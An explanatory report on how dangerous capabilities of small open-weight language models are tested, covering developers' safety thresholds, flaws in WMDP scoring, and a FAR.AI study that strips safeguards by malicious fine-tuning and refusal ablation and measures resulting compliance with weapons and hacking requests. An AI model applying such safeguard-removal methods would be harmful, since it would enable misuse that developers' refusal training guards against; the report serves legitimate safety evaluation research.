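# Evidence on hazardous capability levels reached by small open-weight language models

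## Small open-weight models, tests of dangerous capability, and developers' thresholds

An open-weight language model is an AI system for producing text whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developers of the best-known chatbots instead keep their models on their own machines and let people use them over the internet. Small open-weight models, with up to about 30 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card or a good laptop. They cost little to use, and the developer has no record of who uses them or for what.

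Companies and academic researchers test language models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer hacking. Several large developers have also published safety frameworks that name the levels of ability at which they promise extra protections. The first models that developers treated as reaching those levels were their own closed products. It is harder to establish whether any small open-weight model has come close, partly because the tests don't measure the same things that the levels describe.

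### Counting parameters

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts in small steps to improve the model's predictions. To produce text, the model splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), then uses its parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A model with more parameters can store more facts and patterns, so people use the parameter count as a rough measure of capacity.

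The parameter count also determines how much memory a model needs. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes. Users often compress them to four bits each, with some loss of quality. The same model then takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card.

In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines most of the computing work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters in total and uses 3.6 billion per token, and Google's Gemma 4 26B uses 3.8 billion. Alibaba's much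 larger Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B has both figures in its name, 480 billion total and 35 billion active.

"Small" here means about 1 to 30 billion parameters in total. The upper limit is approximate, and models of 31 or 32 billion count as borderline cases because developers often release models of that size and some of the best-documented tests concern them. The limit groups together models that need very different amounts of computation. A dense model of 32 billion parameters does roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-20b. Parameter count also doesn't reflect the quality of training. Many of today's small models beat GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, on general tests.

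### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can guard against misuse by filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns, checking users' identities, closing accounts and training the model to refuse harmful requests. If someone finds a way around one of these safeguards, the developer can fix it for all users at once.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguard certain to come with them is refusal training, which anyone who has the weights can undo by training the model further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason to protect the weights of highly capable models, because releasing them may allow the removal of any safeguards, whether trained into the model or added around it.

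Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone. A company can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but if it deletes an open-weight model from its website, copies that others have downloaded will still work, and later corrections may not reach them.

Testers of an open-weight model need to know what it can do once the safeguards are gone and other people have worked on improving it, whereas for a hosted model they want to know what a user could get from it despite the safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate what an attacker with the expected access could extract, and gives fine-tuning (further training) as the example for a model whose weights OpenAI will release. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in use, because better tools and prompting methods keep appearing.

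Developers' testing practices vary. Before publishing Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Meta tested it without malicious fine-tuning. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the evaluators assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. That assumption is questionable for an open-weight model, since one expert can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

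### Three kinds of test

Researchers use harmless proxy tasks to estimate whether a model would help people build a weapon, because they can't test this by having people build one. Most published results come from knowledge questions, laboratory troubleshooting questions or agent tasks.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. The evaluator gives the model a few hundred or a few thousand questions, usually multiple-choice, and a program counts the right answers. A widely used set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Automatic grading makes it easy to compare dozens of models of every size on the same questions. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns 25%, so only scores above that are evidence of knowledge.

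A high score on such a test shows that a model can recognise a correct fact among wrong ones, but not whether it could explain the fact to a beginner, put the steps of a task in order or notice a user's mistake. A low score is somewhat more informative, since a model that cannot pick out the right fact is unlikely to supply it unprompted. However, a model that knows the right answer can still score poorly if it gives the answer in the wrong format. Code World Model and another model in Meta's assessment sometimes did this, and Meta had a second language model extract the intended answer before scoring. A user can also give a poorly informed model the documents it lacks.

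Laboratory troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to check or change. They test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, uses this kind of question for virology. Human specialists also answered the questions, and their score serves as an expert baseline. In related tests, a model must find the error in a written protocol or plan an experiment.

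These questions come closer to testing what stops a beginner, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work is finding out why something failed. But they are still written questions, and their writers have already chosen the details that matter. A novice in a real laboratory may not know which observation to report, and may be unable to carry out good advice. Wet-lab studies avoid these limitations by having people do real but harmless laboratory work. OpenAI lists them among its "deep dives", the slower and more expensive assessments it uses to check its automated tests.

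In an agent task, the model acts on a computer through a program called a scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a test machine and sends back the output until the model succeeds or runs out of time. Hacking suits this format because success is easy to verify. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a hidden string in a deliberately flawed system, so success can be verified by checking the string. Cybench, a common benchmark, consists of 40 such challenges from professional-level competitions.

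Scores depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. In its assessment of Code World Model, Meta allowed ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@10. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on a single attempt would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) under pass@10 if the attempts are independent. Meta's evaluators chose pass@10 because real attackers can also try repeatedly. This is fair if failed attempts go unnoticed, but it overstates the success of an attacker whom a failed attempt would expose.

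Agent tasks have the advantage that the model must carry out a task instead of describing how to do it, but they can overstate or understate its ability. A capture-the-flag challenge is known to contain a flaw, and nobody is defending the system. Meta acknowledged that its tests had no full corporate network, with the monitoring software and human defenders that make real attacks harder. These differences tend to overstate how well a model would do against a real company. However, Meta gave the models only a command line and Python, and acknowledged that better tools might have brought out more ability.

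### Uplift

Developers base their frameworks on how much a model adds to what people can already do. This uplift is the difference between a person's success at a task with the model and their success with whatever else is available. In a hypothetical test, if 20 of 100 novices completed a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 of 100 completed it when they also had the model, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

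A test that puts questions to the model alone cannot measure uplift, because it involves no person and no comparison group. A model with a great deal of hazardous knowledge can provide little uplift if the same knowledge is easy to find by searching, and a model with middling scores might provide more if it gets people past the point where they usually give up.

### The thresholds of four developers

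OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have written thresholds for at least some of these dangers. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still follow its two levels, High and Critical. A revision is coming, as OpenAI announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google's framework, which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Meta's threat scenarios come from its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, and its evaluators were still applying them in May 2026.

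In plain words, the thresholds are these:

| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. | The model removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. |
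| Google, Critical Capability Levels | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The level also covers radiological and nuclear threats. | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. |
| Meta, threat scenarios | CB1: medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill. CB2: high-impact biological weapons spread to highly skilled people. | Cyber 1: automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Cyber 2: automated discovery and reliable use of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. |
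| Anthropic | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: the model can take the place of the few experts whose scarcity now holds back new weapons. | The policy's table of thresholds has no row for hacking. |

OpenAI's second level, Critical, is well above High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates that a model is Critical in cyber if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when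 given only a goal.

Google, by contrast, has added a lower threshold. Its "Tracked Capability Level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats covers uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Under this definition, a small model could reach this level before any of the biological and chemical thresholds in the table.

Meta gives each assessment a risk rating. It rated Code World Model "moderate" and released it. The higher ratings in the 2025 framework are "high", for models that give significant uplift toward one of the scenarios, and "critical", for models that would uniquely enable someone to carry one out.

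Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19 is the most specific about whom the model helps. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, which without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Tests for biological and chemical risks give less attention to chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Meta's evaluators also concentrated on biological agents. A developer can therefore judge a model to be below a "biological and chemical" threshold based mostly on biological tests.

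Developers also use different baselines, and the choice can decide the result. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Meta tested Code World Model against three larger open-weight models that were already available, to see whether releasing it would add to the risk they posed. A new model that exactly matched the existing ones would add no risk by Meta's comparison, yet it could still give a novice substantial help compared with the tools of 2021.

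A good argument for Meta's approach is that one more copy of an ability anyone can already download changes little. The argument against it is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the field can advance a long way in steps that all look small. OpenAI and Google also consider what other companies' models can do, but later, when they decide which safeguards a model above a threshold needs. To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than that competitor.

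### From a score to a threshold

All of these thresholds describe effects in the world, such as a novice making a weapon or a company losing control of its network. A test score measures a model's answers under set conditions. To conclude from a score that a model has reached a threshold, an evaluator has to assume that the score reflects a general ability, that the ability would help an actual person, and that this person would have failed without it. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, so no score on WMDP, VCT or Cybench is enough to show that a model has reached a threshold.

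Developers use judgement to decide whether test results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have crossed one. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results along with other evidence and may ask for deeper study. Google uses "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores and are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive.

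A developer may also assign a High classification as a precaution. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A small model that matches the score of a larger one treated as High by its developer therefore warrants a closer look, but the matching score does not establish that either model would meaningfully help novices cause such harm.

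Even a perfect benchmark score may be weak evidence of dangerous capability. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model on real software. It designated Astra its first Critical model in cyber only on the basis of all this evidence together.

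Scores are more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A small model is probably below a threshold if evaluators made a serious effort to get its best performance and it still did far worse than larger models that their developers placed below that threshold after thorough testing. For an open-weight model, that effort has to include further training. Otherwise, the result applies only to the model as released.

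### Which models get a full assessment

Developers apply these frameworks mainly to their most capable models. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. In practice, this means every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, major new agents, and significant changes such as the release of a model's weights. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one below the High level ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have jumped. Google carries out its full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For other models, it may first consider factors such as origin, size and general benchmark scores to decide whether they need the full assessment.

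It is reasonable to fully assess only a developer's largest model while that model is below a threshold. A full assessment takes months of specialists' time, and the model's smaller relatives are almost certainly below the threshold too. Once the largest model reaches the threshold, this inference no longer holds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, consists of a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in both cyber and biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). These models are closed, but they show that a developer's cheaper models can share the flagship's classification.

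Each framework also covers only its own company's models. A small model from Alibaba, whose Qwen family is among the most widely used, falls under none of the four. Outside researchers do most of the testing of such models, and they usually have the resources for multiple-choice questions and capture-the-flag challenges but seldom for a laboratory study with human participants. Many small models have no published assessment of dangerous capabilities, which is not evidence that those capabilities are low.

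## The WMDP test and what its scores say about a small model

Most published hazardous-knowledge scores for small open-weight models come from WMDP. How evaluators ask the questions and count the answers can change a score by ten points or more, and some of these effects are larger for small models.

### How researchers built the test

Before 2024, government institutes and the large developers mostly used private questions to test for weapons-related knowledge, so outsiders could not repeat the tests or try them on other models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a public alternative. Academics and technical consultants, led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, worked out how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote four-option questions about the knowledge those stages require. At least two experts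 from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so WMDP's questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge, such as earlier steps in the same research, neighbouring topics or single components. Experts flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team removed them. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export-control rules.

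The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two open-weight models, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions. This is some evidence that scores on the public test track more hazardous knowledge, but it comes from two models and from questions in the same format.

The first release of the WMDP test had 4,157 questions. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at a machine-learning conference later in 2024 has 3,668, which is now the usual count. These comprise 1,273 questions in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity. The biology questions mostly ask for facts. In the first release, about half of the cyber questions asked the model to review machine-level code, a program function or captured network traffic, which takes skill as well as memory. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5%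 in biology and 42.9% in cyber, so a "WMDP score" means little unless the evaluator says which part it covers.

WMDP is easy to grade and easy to obtain. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* is a ready-made version in a test library from the UK government, and other common libraries include it too. Its multiple-choice questions also work on base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation. WMDP was also designed to test "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Researchers often try unlearning methods on models of around 7 billion parameters, because models of that size take little compute to train, and report WMDP scores before and after.

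Li and colleagues suggested treating a high WMDP score as a reason for closer evaluation, for example by biosecurity experts, not as proof of danger. They also warned that many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data, so a model may have memorised a fact without understanding it.

WMDP's questions can also end up in training data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, deliberately trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of gpt-oss-20b, on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to raise its biological abilities as far as they could. They measured the result on other tests. A developer that trained on the questions by accident and then reported a WMDP score would make its model look more dangerous than it is. Larger models generally memorise more of their training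 data, so leaked questions probably inflate their scores at least as much as those of small models.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of WMDP's questions and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its score s is then k + 0.25 × (1 − k), and solving for k gives:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, 55% to knowing 40%, and 85% to knowing 80%. Zephyr-7B's scores of 65.5% in biology and 42.9% in cyber correspond to knowing 54% and 24% of the answers.

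Scores that aren't corrected for guessing overstate what every model knows, and they do so most for weak models, which include most small models. At a score of 40%, half of the right answers are lucky guesses, compared with about one in seventeen at 85%. Uncorrected scores also make weak models seem closer to strong ones than they are. A model scoring 40% appears to know nearly half as much as one scoring 85%, but by the corrected scores, 20% and 80%, it knows only a quarter as much.

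The correction widens the margin of error by a third. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of 4.5 points either way for its 32-billion-parameter model on the chemistry questions, which becomes 6 points after correction. A gap of a few points between two small models' chemistry scores may therefore be due to chance.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that always ruled out two wrong options and guessed between the other two would score 50%, and the formula would count it as knowing a third of the answers, though it knew none outright. Some models can rule out wrong options without knowing any biology.

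### Answering without the question

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Under the formula that corrects for guessing, that score would mean knowing 28% of the answers, although the rule uses no knowledge.

They also gave three models the answer options without the questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Meta's Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, 50.1%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's training data reportedly stops in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

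All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, 31.8% of the total. If they had guessed blindly, they would have shared about 20 correct answers. If each had kept its score but succeeded on unrelated questions, they would have shared about 180. The models were evidently responding to the same cues in the options.

O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Their figures imply that the three models score between 27% and 34% on this subset when given only the answer options, which is not far above blind guessing.

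A model that sees only the answer options can also choose correctly by using knowledge of the subject to work out what the question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes this from picking the odd one out. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if models choose the right option and the question they infer differs from the real one. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare inferred questions with the real ones, so some of the 405 questions may have tested real knowledge. If so, the robust subset is somewhat too hard, and part of the fall in scores on it is not due to shortcuts.

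### The same questions without options

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models in a format called cloze, in which the model is not shown the list of options. The evaluator gives the model the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer's wording, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The researchers excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

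The table gives results for four small models that their developers trained to follow instructions. Google developed Gemma, and the Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo and Tülu. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

| Model | All biology questions | Robust subset | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% (52%) | 54% (38%) | 38% (17%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% (55%) | 56% (42%) | 45% (27%) |
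| Tülu 3 8B | 70% (59%) | 61% (49%) | 50% (33%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% (63%) | 65% (53%) | 46% (28%) |

Each model lost 8 to 10 points on the robust subset and 20 to 26 points in the cloze format, where Tülu 3 8B moved ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. The Allen Institute made Tülu 3 8B by further training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the two models learned most of their biology from the same text. The difference between their scores probably has more to do with the training each developer added to the base model.

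Shortcuts make a model look more dangerous than it is, and weak models get a larger share of their right answers from shortcut questions. The 405 shortcut questions account for 43% of Gemma 3 4B's right answers and 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's, compared with 32% for a model with a perfect score. O'Brien and colleagues published no such breakdown for the largest models, so the evidence for this trend comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

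The cloze format, by contrast, can underestimate what a model knows. A model may know a fact but assign a low probability to the test writer's phrasing of it, and so score a wrong answer in more familiar words higher. Llama 3.1 8B probably knows between 28% and 53% of the answers, less than the 63% its ordinary score suggests.

Meta's evaluators saw a similar fall in scores on questions with more than one right answer. Their private test of knowledge about laboratory work with biological agents has 200 questions with one right option and 100 with several. The four models scored between 70% and 77% on the first kind and between 29% and 42% on the second. Part of the gap comes from lucky guesses, since a whole set of right options is much harder to guess than one. Meta's model, by far the smallest of the four, scored 41 points lower on the second kind, while the others scored 31 to 36 points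 lower. This fits the idea that easy formats inflate small models' scores the most, but with only 100 questions of the second kind, the margins of error are too wide to confirm it.

The same four models scored only 13% to 25% on BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Its material differs from WMDP's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

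### Refusals

A model gets no credit for questions it refuses to answer, so refusals make it look safer than its knowledge warrants. Wallace and colleagues found that the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a written biology test because it refused to answer.

WMDP avoids most of this problem because its questions are harmless and models seldom refuse them. Evaluators can also avoid refusals through answer-likelihood scoring. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first, and the scorer takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) includes this method in its software for testing open-weight models with and without safeguards.

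Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a word that would begin an apology, 5% to B, 2% each to A and C, and 1% to D. In a conversation this model would almost certainly refuse, but the scorer records B because it is the most probable of the four answer letters. Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way in their own experiments. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can get.

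Answer-likelihood scoring requires the model to answer immediately. Many recent models answer better after writing out their reasoning, so this method can make them look safer than they are. This effect depends more on how the developer trained the model than on the model's size. It matters most in comparisons, because a small model's immediate answers can't be fairly compared with a large model's reasoned ones.

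Meta let each model write up to 65,536 tokens and counted the refusals. Gpt-oss-120b refused 0.45% of the cyber questions in WMDP, 0.63% of the biology questions and 1.72% of the chemistry questions. On Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, it refused 3.75% of the questions with one right answer and 3.29% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder refused no questions on any of these tests, and Meta's own model refused 0.12% of the cyber questions. Answering every refused WMDP question correctly would have raised gpt-oss-120b's scores by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

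Refusals are harder to count in agent tasks. On some hacking challenges in Cybench, gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy but didn't carry it out. Meta's evaluators called these responses "soft refusals" and suggested they may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. There were only eight hard challenges, and the other three models solved one each, so the effect on its total score was probably small. Soft refusals are easy to mistake for inability because the model doesn't explicitly decline.

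In Meta's tests, almost all the refusals came from one of the large models used for comparison. If a large model refuses often and a small one rarely does, the large model's score falls and the small model seems closer to it in capability than it is. Evaluators therefore need to deal with refusals in both models.

Unlearning can hide knowledge more thoroughly than refusal training does. Li and colleagues used it to cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, or from 54% to 6% after correction for guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. But when they applied it to Mistral 7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, and then trained that model further on cybersecurity text, its cyber score recovered. A low WMDP score can therefore make an unlearned open-weight model look much safer than it would be if someone trained it further. Unlearning also worked on Yi-34B, so these results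 don't show that the problem is specific to small models.

### Prompts, formats and tools

Evaluators can also underestimate what a model knows by prompting it poorly. Meta's team tried six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) on its own model in four biology tests. The best prompt beat the worst by 3.5 to 5.1 points, depending on the test. Using no system prompt scored best or nearly best each time, and telling the model to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts did not raise scores. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the margins of error on the three tests from SecureBio are about 6 to 8 points.

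Testing a model with only one prompt risks making it look slightly safer than it is. Meta reported the best result it observed, which slightly overstates the model's capability because the best score is partly due to luck. The evaluators published this comparison for only one model, so it cannot show whether small models are more sensitive to prompts.

Wrongly formatted answers also make a model look safer than it is. Meta had to repair answers from its own model and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, so the problem is not limited to small models. However, models with little training in following instructions are more prone to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much unfamiliarity with the format affected a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained. They trained it further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out hazardous biology, and its score on the robust subset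 rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. This gain is small, but the model had already seen many questions of that type.

Tools can change a score far more. One of Meta's tests asks about findings that usually appear in a single scientific paper. Scores rose steeply when the evaluators gave the models a search tool with access to all the relevant papers, and this test was the only one in its set on which any model reached the level of human experts. WMDP is normally a closed-book test, so it can make a small model look safer than it would be with a search engine or a folder of documents. This probably matters more for small models, which hold fewer facts and have more to gain from looking them up. Meta's evaluators add that good tools may hide differences between models.

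O'Brien and colleagues point out that the gain matters less if a person with the same search tool could find the answer without the model. It matters more if the person would need the model's help to understand the paper, and a multiple-choice score can't distinguish the two cases.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can have a model answer a question several times independently and score only the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on two biology tests and found no improvement. Voting removes occasional slips, but if the model favours a wrong answer, asking again will mostly produce the same answer.

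Pass@10, the measure from Meta's hacking tests, is much higher than a model's single-attempt success rate when that rate is low. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

Measuring whether a model succeeds at least once in ten tries suits hacking, because the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. It would be useless for WMDP, where a model guessing at random would pass about 94% of the time. For its biology and chemistry tests, Meta instead averaged the score over repeated runs.

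Pass@10 narrows the relative gap between weak and strong models. If a small model succeeds on 5% of single attempts and a large one on 30%, the large model's success rate is six times as high. Their pass@10 scores would be about 40% and 97%, a ratio of less than two and a half. Reading pass@10 as an ordinary success rate therefore overestimates every model, and weak models proportionally the most.

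A pass@10 score doesn't determine the single-attempt rate either. One model might have a 5% chance on every challenge, while another has a 50% chance on a tenth of the challenges and no chance on the rest. Both succeed on 5% of single attempts, but the first would score about 40% under pass@10 and the second about 10%. Attempts also may not be independent, because a model that lacks a necessary technique will fail in the same way each time.

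Ten attempts may also be too few when testing a small model that anyone can run at home. An attacker who pays only for electricity can let the model try hundreds of times, as long as the target doesn't notice the failures. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would score about 10% under pass@10, but it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

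## Hazardous knowledge by model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families

The best evidence on how hazardous knowledge varies with model size comes from a study published in July 2025 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Dombrowski and colleagues gave the same tests to ten models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, five from Meta's Llama 3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They tested each model as released and again with its safeguards removed. As far as the researchers knew, neither company had published tests of its models without safeguards.

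Models in the same family have similar training data and methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing unrelated models. The Llama comparison isolates size imperfectly because its five models come from versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which Meta released over several months in 2024.

### How the researchers removed safeguards and scored the models

The team used two methods to remove the models' refusals. The first, fine-tuning, had a malicious version, which used harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and a benign version, which used ordinary conversations containing only safe answers. The team included the benign version because developers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they adapt it. The second method, refusal ablation, edits the weights without training to suppress an internal signal that accompanies refusals. Neither method was meant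 to teach a model biology or hacking.

Each model then underwent three kinds of test. The first was WMDP, scored by the likelihood the model assigned to each answer so that a tendency to refuse would not hide its knowledge.

The second test measured compliance with dangerous requests. The researchers had a language model write open-ended questions about attacks, 283 on biological weapons and 516 on hacking, and kept only those that a safety filter classed as unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each response complied or refused. The team published no reference answers, to avoid spreading hazardous information, so a compliant response counts in full even if it is vague or mistaken.

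The third test used 100 harmless trivia questions to check whether removing the safeguards had damaged the model in general. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the answers.

### Scores before and after removal

The table gives the main results in percent. The compliance figures are for the biology requests.

| Model | WMDP biology, as released | WMDP cyber, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance after malicious fine-tuning | Compliance after refusal ablation |
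|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 36 | 2 | 58 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 40 | 3 | 70 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 46 | 0 | 73 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 57 | 18 | 78 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 62 | 3 | 80 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51 | 34 | 74 | 51 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 | 41 | 75 | 79 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 53 | 43 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 61 | 20 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 | 63 | 21 | 92 | 98 |

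Refusal ablation results are missing for two models. The team found no usable signal for the method in the smallest Qwen model and could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama model on its hardware.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' hazardous knowledge. Biology accuracy in the five Llama models moved by a point at most. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 0.5B, which lost six points in biology after malicious fine-tuning, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, which lost eight or nine points in cyber after benign fine-tuning on the larger set of conversations. Meta's and Alibaba's safety training had evidently made the models less likely to answer but had not erased their knowledge.

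Compliance changed far more. As released, four of the five Llama models complied with 3% or fewer of the dangerous biology requests. Refusal ablation raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from almost none to 98%. Benign fine-tuning without ablation raised it to 74% with the smaller set of conversations and 86% with the larger. Someone who fine-tunes a small model for a harmless purpose and posts it online may therefore unknowingly publish a model without working safeguards.

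The Qwen models were much less cautious as released. They complied with 20% to 75% of the biology requests, and the smallest two complied most. Removing their safety behaviour made little difference because they had so little of it. After malicious fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 0.5B complied less often. The study doesn't explain this, but the training also damaged the model's general ability, so some of its responses may have been too poor for the grader to count as compliance.

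Malicious fine-tuning lowered most of the models' scores on the trivia test. The share of good answers fell from 80% to 58% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 93% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 97% to 92% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Refusal ablation changed the Llama models' scores by at most two points, and the largest loss among the Qwen models was five points. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from a small Llama model.

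### Accuracy times compliance

A model that knows a great deal but refuses to share it gives an attacker nothing, and neither does a willing model that knows nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues combined the two in one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the smallest Llama model a score of 0.57 × 0.02, or about 0.01, as released and 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33, after malicious fine-tuning. The largest Llama model scores 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03, as released and 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, after the same fine-tuning. With the safeguards removed, the largest model scores about twice as high as the smallest. A little over half of that difference comes from greater accuracy and the rest from greater compliance.

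The compliance part of the score depends on how refusals were removed. Refusal ablation gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.73 (0.74 × 0.98), higher than the 0.68 of the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored lower because it never received ablation, the more effective method. With the 99% compliance of Llama 3.3 70B, it would have scored 0.84.

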